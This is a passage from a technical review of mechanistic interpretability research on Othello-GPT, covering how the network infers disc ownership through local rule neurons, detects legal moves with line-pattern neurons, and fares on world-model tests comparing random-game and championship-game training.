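| black, white, black | black, white, black | yours, mine, yours | wrong on C4 |
| white, white, white, with E4 also white and F4 empty | white, white, white | mine, mine, mine | wrong on all three |

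In 37 of the 50 games, B4 and C4 both belonged to the player who had just played A4, as the rule assumes. In another six, at least one of them was empty, and L1N421 stayed inactive. In the remaining seven, at least one was "mine", and the neuron pushed that square the wrong way. The neuron was right about both squares in 37 (84%) of the 44 games in which it was active.

The network corrected all seven mistakes. In one game, the probe labelled C4 "yours" after the second layer, gave no clear label after the third and labelled it "mine" after the fourth. The correct label appeared by the fourth layer in five of the seven games and by the fifth in the other two. The note does not identify which components made the corrections.

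L1N421 stays inactive when B4 is empty because a first-layer neuron, L0N377, strongly inhibits it whenever a player takes A4 before anyone has taken B4. If B4 is already in the move list, three attention heads carry that information to A4's position in the list and switch L0N377 off. The check on C4 presumably works in a similar way.

Othello-GPT uses several neurons to work out whose disc is on C4. In the original position, neuron L1N421 supplied about 37% of the change towards "yours", and about 60% of its activation came from the A4 token. The rule "A4 has just been played, so the column below is yours" therefore accounts for 20–25% of the change. Two other neurons in the same layer, which also push several squares below A4 towards "yours", account for much of the rest.

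L1N421 shows that Othello-GPT contains at least one rule heuristic of the kind Lin and colleagues describe, but one neuron is weak evidence about the whole network. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) searched for such rules by fitting a small decision tree to each neuron. The tree predicts the neuron's activation from the answers to up to four yes/no questions about the board, the latest move and the latest flips. Neurons that fit such rules well were concentrated in the sixth and seventh layers, which mostly deal with legal moves. The first five layers seemed to compute the board in a more distributed way.

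This counts against a version of the theory in which each ownership rule has its own neuron. But the method is less suited to the early layers. The trees use features of the true, finished board, while an early neuron may respond to something that isn't visible there, such as who originally placed a disc. An early neuron that the trees fit poorly could therefore still follow a simple local rule.

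### Labels that change between layers

If the network adds up rules that are often but not always right, its estimate for a square should sometimes move in the wrong direction before it settles. Lin and colleagues saw this when they applied a linear probe after every layer. Across different games and stages of the game, the probability that a square is "yours" often rose and then fell again within the first five layers.

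They had trained the probe on activations after the seventh layer, so some of this movement could reflect a change in how the network stores the board rather than a change in the estimate. Nanda and colleagues found that probes trained separately on each layer have similar directions, so a change in storage probably explains only part of the movement.

The changing estimates could also come from a more systematic method. Nanda and colleagues describe the network as refining its features from layer to layer, and any procedure that improves on a rough first estimate could produce the same readings. Lin and colleagues say they cannot rule out a single succinct algorithm operating alongside the local rules, although their best guess is that there are only rules.

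The estimates seem to end up in one place, whatever produces them. Singh and colleagues removed their probe's directions from the activations after the sixth layer and trained a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, the same as guessing, so there was no second linear copy of the board. When rules disagree about a square, the model therefore has to reconcile them in a shared representation.

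### Copying colours from earlier moves

Maar (2025), in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, looked for a mechanism that would cover the whole board. Maar proposes a Previous Color Circuit, in which attention heads copy each disc's colour from earlier positions and the MLP then only has to add the new disc and flip the discs it captures.

Maar found that Othello-GPT's attention hardly varies from game to game. Averaged over the heads, the attention weights had a variance of only 0.0007 across 200 games. The heads mostly take a fixed weighted sum over earlier moves, usually giving less weight to moves further back. When a move flips a disc, the disc's colour copied from that move counts especially strongly, so the sum tends to favour the disc's colour after its latest flip.

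One can write a simplified version of the idea as a formula. For a given square, let $r_j$ be the network's estimate after move $j$, with $+1$ for mine and $-1$ for yours. Let $f_j$ be 1 if move $j$ flipped the disc and 0 otherwise. The estimate copied to move $t$ is positive for mine and negative for yours:

$$\hat r_t = \sum_{d \ge 1} a_d\,(-1)^d\,\bigl(r_{t-d} - \beta f_{t-d}\bigr).$$

The weights $a_d$ fall with distance, and $(-1)^d$ swaps the labels at odd distances. A disc that has just flipped always belongs to the player who has just moved, so it counts as "yours" at that position. $\beta$ gives that label extra weight.

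Maar's example concerns D3 after move 20, which White played. Black had flipped D3 to black on move 17, but after move 19 the network wrongly represented it as white. Suppose that the estimate after move 18 was right, that the weights for distances 1, 2 and 3 are 3, 2 and 1, and that the extra weight for a flip is $\beta = 2$. The three terms are then −3, +2 and +3. They add up to +2, which means "mine", or black, because Black is about to move. Without $\beta$ they would add up to 0. In the actual network, attention in the second layer changed D3 from white to black. A neuron in the same layer then detected that White's latest move had captured D3 along a diagonal, and marked it as flipped and white.

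To test the circuit more widely, Maar reduced the input of each attention layer to its average plus the directions for mine, yours and flipped. Over 64,000 games, the colours in the layer's output agreed with those in the normal output for 81.8% of discs, and for up to 97% in some combinations of layer, move and square. When only the flipped direction was added to the average, agreement was 76.8%. Random guessing would agree half the time, so the circuit captures much of what the attention layers do, though Maar calls it a rough approximation.

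The second half of the theory failed. Maar had seen several neurons that seemed to detect particular flips, and wrote a family of rules for them. Each rule specifies a direction, the number of the opponent's discs flipped in that direction (one to six), and the disc at the end of the line, which already belongs to the player who has just moved. Maar matched neurons to rules by comparing their average activations when each rule did and did not apply. For each move, Maar then kept only the neurons whose rules applied and replaced every other neuron's activation with its average. If the theory were right, the remaining neurons should still have detected the flips, but they did no better than when Maar ablated every neuron, except in later layers, where the test left many neurons in place.

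Maar takes this as "mild evidence" against Lin and colleagues' view that individual neurons carry out interpretable rules, but notes that the test covered only one narrow family of rules and that the code may have had a bug. The test could also fail even if the model relies mostly on local rules. Maar's rules describe a capture completely, while L1N421 never checks whether the line ends in a disc of the right colour. If the model works out ownership by adding up many incomplete rules, each responsible for perhaps a quarter of a change, then keeping only a few neurons would destroy the result. The failure is therefore stronger evidence against the idea that a single neuron handles each flip than against local rules in general.

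In Maar's study, copying the previous colour is a general procedure for the whole board, although different heads specialise in different regions. Deciding which discs have flipped, however, seems to involve many neurons that nobody has yet sorted into a simple scheme.

### What eight layers allow

The network's design may explain why it uses unreliable rules. Replaying the game one move at a time would take about one layer per move, as Nanda and colleagues note, and Othello-GPT has only eight layers. For the 6×6 network, *othello gpt 1* estimates that replay would take 31 layers, yet the probes show that about five are enough. Othello-GPT completes its boards at about the same layer for every move, so the information that attention heads copy between positions in the first few layers must be incomplete.

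*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) proves that a transformer can exactly track any system with a finite number of states over $T$ steps using only $\lceil \log_2 T \rceil$ layers, or six layers for 60 moves. The method treats each move as a function that turns any board into the next one. The first layer combines the functions for neighbouring moves, such as 1 with 2 and 3 with 4. The next layer combines the results into functions for four moves, the layer after that into functions for eight, and so on. These intermediate functions are exact even though each covers only some of the moves, and computing them doesn't require a finished board.

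The construction is difficult to apply to Othello-GPT because it needs vectors of length $2|Q| + 2$, where $|Q|$ is the number of possible states, and Othello-GPT's vectors have length 512. An Othello board has about $7 \times 10^{29}$ arrangements, counting three possibilities for each of 60 squares and two for each of the four centre squares, though many of them cannot occur in a game. The construction also uses a deeper MLP in each layer than Othello-GPT has.

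Some problems allow a much more compact version of this method. For example, rearranging a set of objects twice gives another rearrangement, which takes no more space to describe than the first. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) trained language models to combine rearrangements and found two mechanisms. One combines them in groups, much like the method above. The other first uses a simple heuristic to exclude some of the possible answers and then combines rearrangements to find the right one. Training can therefore produce exact parallel methods, and these can include a heuristic.

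This method is harder to apply to Othello because which discs a move flips depends on the colours already on the board. A function for several moves would have to cover many possible colourings, and none of these results gives a short way to write it down. There are also signs that Othello-GPT does not combine moves in pairs. Its attention heads mostly average broadly over one player's moves rather than selecting the particular positions that need combining. Combining 60 moves in pairs also takes six layers, yet Hazineh and colleagues' four-layer network behaved much like the full one.

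A different parallel scheme fits the evidence better. Every position starts with a rough estimate of the board and repeats two steps. It first computes which discs its own move flips, using the current estimate of the board before that move. Then it gives each disc the colour set by the latest move that placed or flipped it. All positions can do this at the same time. The estimates for the first few moves soon become exact, and a later estimate becomes exact once all the earlier flips it depends on are right. This can take far fewer rounds than there are moves, because discs in different parts of the board may not affect each other for a long time.

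The procedure can be described briefly, and the Previous Color Circuit resembles its second step. In principle, fixed attention could carry out that step exactly if its weights at least halved with each move back, because the latest flip would then outweigh all earlier ones combined. But the signal from a flip ten moves ago would be only about a thousandth of its original strength, so in practice the network would need a less precise method. If the network used this scheme, each layer should represent the board accurately up to some point in the game and less accurately afterwards, which is what Maar observed. This evidence is only suggestive, since a collection of heuristics would probably also do worse in longer games, and none of these studies tests the scheme directly.

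*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) explains that transformers can solve only problems that a highly parallel circuit of fixed depth can solve, which excludes inherently sequential ones. But this limit concerns inputs of unlimited length, so it does not show that eight layers are too few for Othello, which ends after at most 60 moves.

The depth argument therefore rules out replaying the game one move at a time and makes unfinished estimates likely, but it does not show that those estimates must come from unrelated heuristics. It also does not explain why L1N421's rule fails to carry over to other parts of the board, as Lin and colleagues found. An MLP needs separate neurons for separate places because it has no built-in way to apply one check to every square, but those neurons could all have followed the same rule.

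If the network does rely on approximations, they increase its prediction loss only slightly. Brodjian and colleagues compared each network's loss with the lowest possible loss for its game. The gap was 0.018 nats per move for standard Othello, on a loss of about 2. It was 0.005 in the game with adjacent placement and flips, where a move flips only 0.27 discs on average, and at most 0.002 in the two games without flips. The games differ in other ways, but the pattern suggests that flips cause most of the remaining error.

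Comparing transformers with recurrent networks is one way to test how much depth matters, because recurrent networks update an internal state after every move and so can replay a game of any length step by step. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) makes this comparison for chess. Both kinds of network read the same lists of moves and have to output the exact position after each one. If recurrent networks trained on Othello also contained rules like that of L1N421, a shortage of layers could not be the main reason such rules form.

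## How Othello-GPT decides which moves are legal

Once Othello-GPT has computed the board state, its last layers have to find the legal moves. This is easier than computing the board because legality depends only on the current position, so the network can check all the squares at once, without following a long chain of flips. It is also easier to study, because researchers can list every reason a move can be legal and look for each one inside the network.

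### Line patterns

An Othello move is legal if its square is empty and at least one line pattern leads away from it. A line pattern is a straight run of one or more of the opponent's discs, starting next to the square, followed by one of the player's own discs. If $s_{d,i}$ is the $i$th square from $s$ in direction $d$, the whole rule in the mine/yours encoding is

$$\text{legal}(s) = \text{empty}(s) \wedge \bigvee_{d}\,\bigvee_{k \ge 1} \bigl[\text{yours}(s_{d,1}) \wedge \dots \wedge \text{yours}(s_{d,k}) \wedge \text{mine}(s_{d,k+1})\bigr],$$

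where $\wedge$ means "and" and $\vee$ means "or". In the opening C5, C4, Black has five legal moves, which depend on seven line patterns:

| Move | Line patterns that make it legal |
|---|---|
| B3 | C4 yours, D5 mine |
| C3 | C4 yours, C5 mine; D4 yours, E5 mine |
| D3 | D4 yours, D5 mine |
| E3 | E4 yours, E5 mine; D4 yours, C5 mine |
| F3 | E4 yours, D5 mine |

The number of possible patterns depends on how far the board extends from a square. If there are $n$ squares in some direction, the run of opposing discs can have any length from 1 to $n-1$, because the last disc has to be the player's own. A corner has seven squares in each of three directions, which makes 3 × 6 = 18 patterns. The same count for every square gives:

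| Squares | Number of squares | Patterns per square | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corners | 4 | 18 | 72 |
| Other edge squares | 24 | 16 | 384 |
| Second ring | 20 | 15 | 300 |
| Third ring | 12 | 17 | 204 |
| Centre | 4 | 19 | 76 |
| Whole board | 64 | | 1,036 |

Lin and colleagues, who proposed that Othello-GPT is a collection of local rules, also count 1,036 patterns in total. But 76 of these are for moves on the four centre squares, where nobody can ever play, so only 960 can make a move legal.

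A single neuron can detect a line pattern because the residual stream has a separate direction for the content of each square. To check the pattern for D3 in the table, a neuron can add 1 for each of "D3 is empty", "D4 is yours" and "D5 is mine", then subtract 2. The result is positive only if all three are true.

A neuron can also cover patterns of several lengths in one direction. Suppose it adds 4 if D3 is empty, 4 if D4 is yours, 2 if D5 is mine, 1 if D5 is yours and 1 if D6 is mine. The sum is at least 10 if a pattern ending at D5 or D6 makes D3 legal, and at most 9 otherwise, so subtracting 9 gives a positive result only in the first case. There are 304 combinations of a playable square and a direction with at least one pattern, and each of Othello-GPT's MLPs has 2,048 neurons, far more than it would need to check each combination with a separate neuron.

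### Pattern neurons

Lin and colleagues counted an MLP neuron as "on" when its activation exceeded a threshold, then compared when each neuron was on with the line patterns present in 60,000 board states. They were looking for pattern neurons, which are on when at least one of a few patterns is present, where all of those patterns make the same move legal. They found 610 neurons that each matched its group of patterns with an F1 score above 0.99.

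The pattern neurons in the fifth, sixth and seventh layers cover 75.2% of all patterns at this standard. When Lin and colleagues included all neurons with an F1 score above 0.9, the share rose to 90.6%. If both percentages are shares of the full 1,036 patterns, and none of the detected patterns belongs to a centre square, coverage of the 960 patterns that can matter would be about 81% at the strict standard and 98% at the looser one.

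These pattern neurons each check a local part of the actual rules, unlike L1N421, whose rule about captures below A4 is sometimes wrong. A line pattern next to an empty square always makes a move there legal, so a pattern neuron gives the wrong answer only if the network's representation of the board is wrong or the neuron responds imperfectly.

To test whether the network uses these neurons, Lin and colleagues ablated each one in games that contained one of its patterns. In the fourth to seventh layers, this lowered the probability of the neuron's move by an average of 1.5 percentage points and raised the probability of every other square by 0.03 points. The first three layers had few pattern neurons. Othello-GPT's loss of about 2 nats per move corresponds to a typical probability of around 13% for a legal move, so removing one neuron lowers that probability by roughly a tenth. Other neurons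 for the same line, or other lines that make the same move legal, could supply the rest.

The smaller, six-layer transformer in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* also has detectors for individual moves. Some sparse features of its last MLP signal that a particular square is legal and contribute directly to that move's logit.

### Why the last layer suppresses legal moves

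In Othello-GPT's eighth and last layer, ablating a pattern neuron instead raises the probability of the move whose patterns it detects, by an average of 15 percentage points. The output weights of these neurons also strongly lower that move's logit. So these neurons respond when a move is legal and make the network less likely to predict it.

Lin and colleagues suspect that this comes from training on random games, where the best prediction gives every legal move the same probability. In the opening above, E3 has two line patterns and D3 has one. If each pattern added an amount $b$ to the logit of its move, the network would make E3 $e^b$ times as likely as D3. With $b = 2$, that is more than seven times as likely, although the two moves should be equally likely. A neuron that subtracts from E3's logit when E3 is legal can reduce the difference.

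On this explanation, earlier layers have already separated legal moves from illegal ones, and the last layer evens out the probabilities. This predicts that the suppression is strongest for moves that are legal along several lines, but nobody has tested this directly. Singh and colleagues left the last layer out of their replacement experiments because it seems to clean up the output and simple rules do not describe it well.

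### Shortcuts based on neighbours and the clock

The logit lens shows when legal moves begin to stand out. Nanda and colleagues used it to record how often the most probable move after each layer was illegal:

| After layer | Illegal top choices (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 21.5 |
| 2 | 15.2 |
| 3 | 11.2 |
| 4 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 4.9 |
| 6 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 0.1 |

In a network with random weights and the same output layer, 85.6% of top choices were illegal. Othello-GPT therefore has useful information about legal moves after one layer, long before its representation of the board is accurate.

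Some of this information probably comes from rules simpler than line patterns. Lin and colleagues found that empty squares next to an occupied square tend to have higher logits than other illegal squares. They suspect that the network uses an occupied neighbour as a sign that a move may be legal. This check doesn't depend on disc colour, so it is an easy way to exclude remote squares before later layers evaluate the rest.

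Lin and colleagues also found clock neurons, such as neuron 18 in the first layer, whose activation depends more on the move number than on which moves the players have made. The move number is useful because edge and corner squares cannot be legal in the first few moves and are more likely to be legal late in the game. The neurons seem to get the move number from the token's position in the list. Lin and colleagues do not know exactly how the network uses these neurons.

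A program that applied the rule of Othello would not need to track the stage of the game, since a move to a corner with no line pattern is illegal at any stage. Clock neurons are therefore clearer evidence of heuristics than pattern neurons are. But their presence doesn't show that they have much influence on the final output, since weak early guesses may matter little once the pattern neurons have acted.

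### Turning neurons into rules

Lin and colleagues already knew which patterns they were looking for. Singh and colleagues fitted a decision tree to each neuron, a method that can find rules without starting from a particular pattern. Each tree tests at most four yes/no facts in a row, drawn from a set of 320. For each of the 64 squares, these facts record whether the square is mine, yours or empty, whether it is the latest move, and whether the latest move flipped it. Singh and colleagues trained the trees on positions from 6,000 games.

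To turn a tree into a rule, they divided its final predictions into high and low activations, choosing the cut that made the values within each group as similar as possible. Every path to a high activation is a list of conditions that must all hold, and the neuron is "on" if the position fits any of these lists. For example, a tree might produce this description:

*(D3 is empty AND D4 is yours AND D5 is mine) OR (D3 is empty AND D4 is yours AND D5 is yours AND D6 is mine).*

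Each neuron's description is an OR of ANDs, the same form as the legality rule. The method also combines separate answers where possible, so "D5 is not yours" and "D5 is not empty" become "D5 is mine". The researchers can then search the descriptions for neurons that should respond to a given pattern.

In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activation (an $R^2$ above 0.7) for 913 of 2,048 neurons, or about 45%. They did better than a sparse linear regression, which uses a weighted sum of the facts, as expected if the neurons respond to combinations of squares rather than to each square separately.

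Singh and colleagues then replaced the well-described neurons in whole groups of layers with the predictions of their trees. The network's accuracy on legal moves stayed high and its output probabilities changed little. Setting the same neurons to zero or to their average activation caused a sharp drop, especially in the sixth and seventh layers. The trees therefore preserve most of what these neurons contribute. But the trees received the true board from outside the network, so the experiment does not show that the network would work equally well if they had to use the network's own representation of the board, which is sometimes wrong.

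### Removing one reason for a move

In the most specific test, Singh and colleagues chose two patterns for each of the 60 playable squares, either of which makes a move there legal. Each pattern had one opposing disc, and one ran along a diagonal while the other ran along a row or column. They randomly made one the target and the other the control, and used the trees to find the neurons that should detect the target. They then set those neurons to zero in two sets of positions, one with only the target pattern and one with only the control. If the neurons detect a particular line, zeroing them should reduce the move's probability much more in the first set.

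| Result | All 60 squares, target | All 60 squares, control | 48 outer squares, target | 48 outer squares, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in the move's probability | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Share falling below 10% of its original value | 0.287 | 0.094 | 0.344 | 0.079 |
| Share falling below 5% | 0.191 | 0.062 | 0.239 | 0.040 |
| Share falling below 1% | 0.058 | 0.015 | 0.077 | 0.0076 |

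The effect is stronger for the target pattern on every measure. On the strictest measure, outside the middle 4×4 area, the share is 0.077 for the target pattern and 0.0076 for the comparison, a tenfold difference. Results were weaker for the 12 squares next to the centre, and Singh and colleagues suggest that the neurons for these squares are more often shared between patterns.

The same figures also show that much of the mechanism is still unexplained. Even in the outer 48 squares, the move lost at least 99% of its probability in fewer than 8% of target cases, and in most cases it kept more than a tenth of it. The test excluded only the control pattern, so some of these moves may have been legal along a third line. Singh and colleagues conclude that other mechanisms also contribute to the prediction.

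Accuracy is a poor measure of these effects. In one example, the logit for D1 fell from 8.6 to 4.0, but illegal moves had logits of only about 2.2. The move lost most of its probability but still ranked above the illegal moves. After the ablations in the outer 48 squares, accuracy was still 99.8%.

### What the trees leave out

More than half of the neurons in the sixth layer have no accurate tree, but they may still follow rules. To describe a pattern with three opposing discs in full, a tree must check those discs, the empty square and the player's own disc at the end, which takes at least five questions when the limit is four. By this count, 428 of the 960 usable patterns are too long, though many of them are rare in play. Trees are also poor at describing neurons whose activation rises gradually with several facts, and calculations shared among a group of neurons.

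A neuron may also take part in several unrelated calculations. Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, argues that this mixing limited Singh and colleagues' results. Zhang trained a six-layer transformer on 6×6 Othello, then a transcoder for each MLP. A transcoder is a wider replacement for an MLP, here with 8,192 features, of which only a few are active at once, and the aim is for each feature to have one meaning. With transcoders, the network's accuracy was 99.3–99.6%, compared with 99.62% for the original.

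Zhang fitted decision trees to these features, and 58.1% of those in the first layer had an F1 score above 0.99. So cleaner units can produce much cleaner rules. But this share fell with depth, to 1.8% in the last layer. Singh and colleagues, by contrast, found their best-described neurons in the sixth and seventh of eight layers.

The two results are hard to compare directly because they concern different networks, and one measures whether a feature is on while the other measures how strongly a neuron fires. Many early features may be easy to describe because they register simple facts, such as which move a player has just made. Zhang also found early features for the history of the game, but Singh and colleagues' trees could not use any history beyond the latest move. According to Zhang, more powerful classifiers would not have helped much. A single tree worked well for over 70% of features,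 while 13–20% involved concepts that none of the supplied facts described adequately. Some of the computation may therefore look unstructured because the researchers did not supply the facts needed to describe it.

### Legal moves before the full board

In the account so far, the network computes the board and then checks it for line patterns. If it did nothing else, the correct moves should never appear before the correct board. To test this, Nanda and colleagues found, for each position, the earliest layer at which their probe read all 64 squares correctly and the earliest layer at which the logit lens gave exactly the right list of legal moves. From about move 30, the list was sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common as the game went on.

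The comparison is stricter for the board than for the moves. A probe that is right on 99% of squares would get all 64 right only about 53% of the time if its errors were independent. Nanda and colleagues therefore repeated the test with two easier standards for the board. One required 90% of the squares to be correct, and the other required only the squares that make each legal move playable. The moves were still often correct before the board met the standard.

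Identifying the legal moves may take less information late in the game. As the board fills up, a larger share of the empty squares is legal, so a rule such as "this empty square is surrounded by the opponent's discs" can do well. If five squares are empty and four of them are legal, even a random choice of four would be exactly right one time in five. Success at an early layer could therefore come from a good guess based only on the empty squares and a few neighbours.

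Nanda and colleagues propose that the network contains multiple circuits, including a simpler one that can find late moves without the full board. They also suggest that this circuit may make an early guess, which later layers refine using the board. This would fit the gradual improvement in the logit lens and the finding that edits to the board still change the network's predictions after move 30. It is also consistent with the neighbour shortcut and the clock neurons, although no experiment has shown that these produce the early answers in the endgame.

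### Is a thousand patterns a short rule?

Lin and colleagues' best guess is that Othello-GPT is a "bag of heuristics". A commenter on their report objected that a list of local checks can itself be a compact algorithm, carried out in parallel. For example, a program that checks which moves are legal may consist of a few nested loops, but running it produces a long series of small checks, which a parallel machine could make all at once. Someone who saw only those checks might take them for unrelated rules, even though they all follow from a rule that can be stated in one sentence.

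The commenter compared the network to a circuit that adds two binary numbers in a fixed number of steps. Adding on paper proceeds from right to left because each column may need a carry from the one before. A parallel circuit avoids the wait by working out every carry directly from the digits. If $a_j$ and $b_j$ are the digits in column $j$, counted from the right, the carry into column $i$ is

$$c_i = \bigvee_{j<i} \Bigl[a_j \wedge b_j \wedge \bigwedge_{j<k<i} (a_k \vee b_k)\Bigr].$$

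In binary addition, a column receives a carry if two 1s produce one in an earlier column and every column in between passes it on. Othello's legality rule has almost the same structure: a line from the empty square must pass through only opposing discs and end at one of the player's own. Engineers would not call an adder a bag of heuristics just because it has many separate gates, none of which performs the addition alone.

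This comparison also suggests a way to define what counts as an algorithm in a fixed circuit. Complexity theorists call a family of circuits uniform if one program can generate the right circuit for every input size. A short program could likewise generate the line patterns for a 6×6, 8×8 or 10×10 board. Under this definition, whether the network's rules have a short common description matters much more than how many rules there are.

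The objection is strong against any argument that relies only on the number of pattern neurons or on each one handling a single square. Another commenter pointed out that even a rule that works anywhere on the board would need to be applied at every location. Since an MLP cannot reuse one check across the board, separate neurons for each square may be close to the best solution available.

Othello-GPT might not have the complete, regular set of checks that a generating rule would produce. At the strict standard, pattern neurons fail to cover about a quarter of patterns, and ablating the known neurons for a line usually leaves much of the move's probability in place. Training also adjusts each weight separately and never includes a statement of that rule. To establish that the checks are regular, researchers would have to show that the neurons for different squares are shifted or rotated copies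 of one another, which nobody has done for the whole board. The weaker results near the centre suggest some irregularity, and L1N421's rule for one column does not carry over to other places.

The network's representations of different squares share some structure. In the probes that Lee and colleagues trained, about 60% of a square's nearest neighbours in vector space are its neighbours on the board. The distance between two squares in rows and columns explains 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors are, compared with 24% for random encodings of the same boards, so the statistics of Othello positions do not fully explain the structure. A network could use such geometry to apply similar checks in different places, but Lee and colleagues did not study how this network uses it. They also do not claim that the network computes with separate vectors for squares and colours.

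### What the errors can show

Othello-GPT sometimes predicts illegal moves, which an exact algorithm would never do. *From States to Dynamics* generated 1,000 games by repeatedly sampling from the network's predictions, and 885 were legal throughout, which is about one illegal move in 500 turns. The paper also estimates a 7.1% cumulative probability of an illegal move by move 58. This is lower than the 11.5% of sampled games with an illegal move, perhaps partly because the estimate leaves out positions where the player to move must pass. Garg had found that Othello-GPT makes more mistakes after a pass.

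The paper also tested whether the network's activations show that an illegal move has been played. After the sixth layer, a linear probe distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. A second probe also had to identify which rule the move broke: playing on an occupied square, failing to capture, or making a move that only the opponent could make. It was right 78% of the time, against 25% for guessing. These results show that a simple probe can read information about the rules from the activations, but they are weak evidence of how Othello-GPT chooses legal moves, because it never saw illegal ones in training.

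The errors do not by themselves show that the legality step relies on heuristics. If the network gets one disc's colour wrong, even a perfect check for line patterns can give an illegal move. Missing pattern neurons would usually make the network give too little probability to a legal move instead. Its top choice would then be illegal only if the other legal moves also scored badly, which is most likely when there are very few of them.

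Experiments that edit the network's internal board help separate the two steps, because they bypass most of the computation that derives the board from the moves played. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the network's lists of legal moves remained almost free of errors even for boards that no legal game can reach. Whether or not its neurons form a regular set, finding legal moves from the board therefore looks much closer to a compact algorithm than computing the board does. To measure how much each step contributes to the remaining errors, researchers could check whether the network's illegal moves would be legal on the board that its own activations represent.

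## Whether Othello models treat the same board as the same

Different orders of moves can lead to the same Othello board. Legality depends only on the board and whose turn it is, so a network that relies on one coherent board should predict the same moves whatever the order. The usual measurements do not test this. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the board, but they may also contain traces of the order of play that could affect the output. Next-move accuracy is also weak evidence, because different boards often allow the same moves.

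### What the next move can hide

Suppose Black opens with either C5 or D6. Both moves flip D5, leaving White with only E4. The two boards differ on C5 and D6, yet White can legally reply with C4, C6 or E6 on both. If White plays C4, Black has the same five legal moves on both boards. Black's legal moves differ on that turn only if White plays C6, because Black can then play C7 after opening with C5 but not after opening with D6. A network that confused the two openings could therefore make several correct predictions before its first error.

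Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that a model has fully recovered a game's rules if it gives exactly the right set of legal moves after every legal sequence. But a model that is nearly always right about the next move can still be far from recovering them, and they give an extreme example. In their version of Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns until the whole grid is full, and a move is illegal only if its column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a model that always gives every column the same probability predicts a legal move in over 99% of states, even though it has no information about the board.

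### Compression and distinction

Vafa and colleagues therefore compare whole continuations. Let $L(s)$ be the set of move sequences that can legally follow an opening $s$. Let $L^m(s)$ be the set that the model accepts, which means that it gives every move in the sequence a probability above 1%. The model's boundary between two openings contains the shortest sequences that it accepts after $s_1$ but not after $s_2$:

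$$\partial^m(s_1,s_2) = \{x_1 \dots x_k \in L^m(s_1) \setminus L^m(s_2) : x_1 \dots x_j \in L^m(s_2) \text{ for all } j<k\}.$$

The true boundary $\partial(s_1,s_2)$ has the same definition, with $L$ replacing $L^m$. For the openings C5 and D6, this boundary includes the sequence "C6, C7".

The compression test uses two openings that reach the same board, such as these:

| Player | First opening | Effect | Second opening | Effect |
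|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | C5 | D5 turns black | D6 | D5 turns black |
| White | C6 | D5 turns white | C6 | D5 turns white |
| Black | D6 | D5 turns black | C5 | D5 turns black |

Both openings end with black discs on C5, D4, D5, D6 and E5 and white discs on C6 and E4. White can play C4 or E6. The same continuations are legal after both openings, so the true boundary is empty. The model passes if its own boundary is also empty, and its compression score is the share of cases it passes. To test this, the researchers sample 30 continuations to the end of the game from the model after one opening. The model fails if it gives any move in them a probability below the 1% threshold after the other opening.

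The distinction test uses openings of equal length that reach different boards. It has two scores:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|\partial^m \cap (L(s_1) \setminus L(s_2))|}{|\partial^m|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|\partial \cap (L^m(s_1) \setminus L^m(s_2))|}{|\partial|}.$$

Precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are real, and recall is the share of real distinctions that the model makes. A model that gave identical predictions after every opening would get a perfect score on the compression test but have a recall of zero.

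### Random games and championship games

Vafa and colleagues tested the two networks that Li and colleagues had trained, one on random games and one on championship games:

| Network | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

They also let each network play out games while replacing some of its moves with other legal ones. Each detour was either a random legal move or the legal move that the network ranked lowest. The table gives the share of games in which the network never made an illegal move.

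| Chance of a detour at each move | Random-game network, random detours | Random-game network, lowest-ranked moves | Championship network, random detours | Championship network, lowest-ranked moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 25% | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

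With a 1% chance of a detour at each of 60 moves, about 55% of games contain none. If the championship network played all of those games legally, it finished only about a quarter to a third of the others without an error. A single detour was often enough to make the network play an illegal move.

The championship network had a perfect score without detours, even though its error rate on human games was 5.17%. At that rate, only about 4% of 60-move games would be free of errors, so the network's own games probably stay close to sequences it saw in training.

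The compression test is very strict. Thirty continuations of about 50 moves require roughly 1,500 checks, and if each check had an independent 0.2% chance of failing, the model would pass the test only about 5% of the time. A score of 0.00 doesn't mean that the championship network treats the two openings as unrelated. The threshold also favours the random-game network, whose probabilities for legal moves are usually far above 1%. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* criticises this kind of threshold as ad hoc, and the choice of threshold can change the scores greatly. When Vafa and colleagues lowered it from 10% to 0.0001% for a model of routes through Manhattan, the compression score rose from 0.16 to 0.99, while distinction recall fell from 1.00 to 0.11.

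Both tests also favor the random-game network because the openings come from random games, and a random detour is the kind of move it saw in training. The same positions are unfamiliar to the championship network. Li and colleagues' experiment without C5 games gives better evidence that the random-game network can handle unfamiliar openings, since it rarely made illegal moves after an opening it had never seen.

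### Why expert games may teach less about the rules

In random games, all legal moves are equally likely, so the network can match their probabilities only by working out which moves are legal. In expert games, a move's correct probability depends on how often good players choose it. A legal blunder may be as rare as an illegal move, so distinguishing the two barely lowers the network's training loss. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* makes this point about chess. *Agentic Large Language Models* concludes more generally that models recover the structure of the world only as far as their data require.

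This explains poor knowledge of legality better than it explains failure on the compression test. If good players choose moves by looking at the board, the best prediction should be the same after both orders of play. Predicting their choices might even require tracking the board in more detail than predicting legal moves does. The championship network may instead have learned to recognise common sequences, which would work well in familiar games and fail after a detour.

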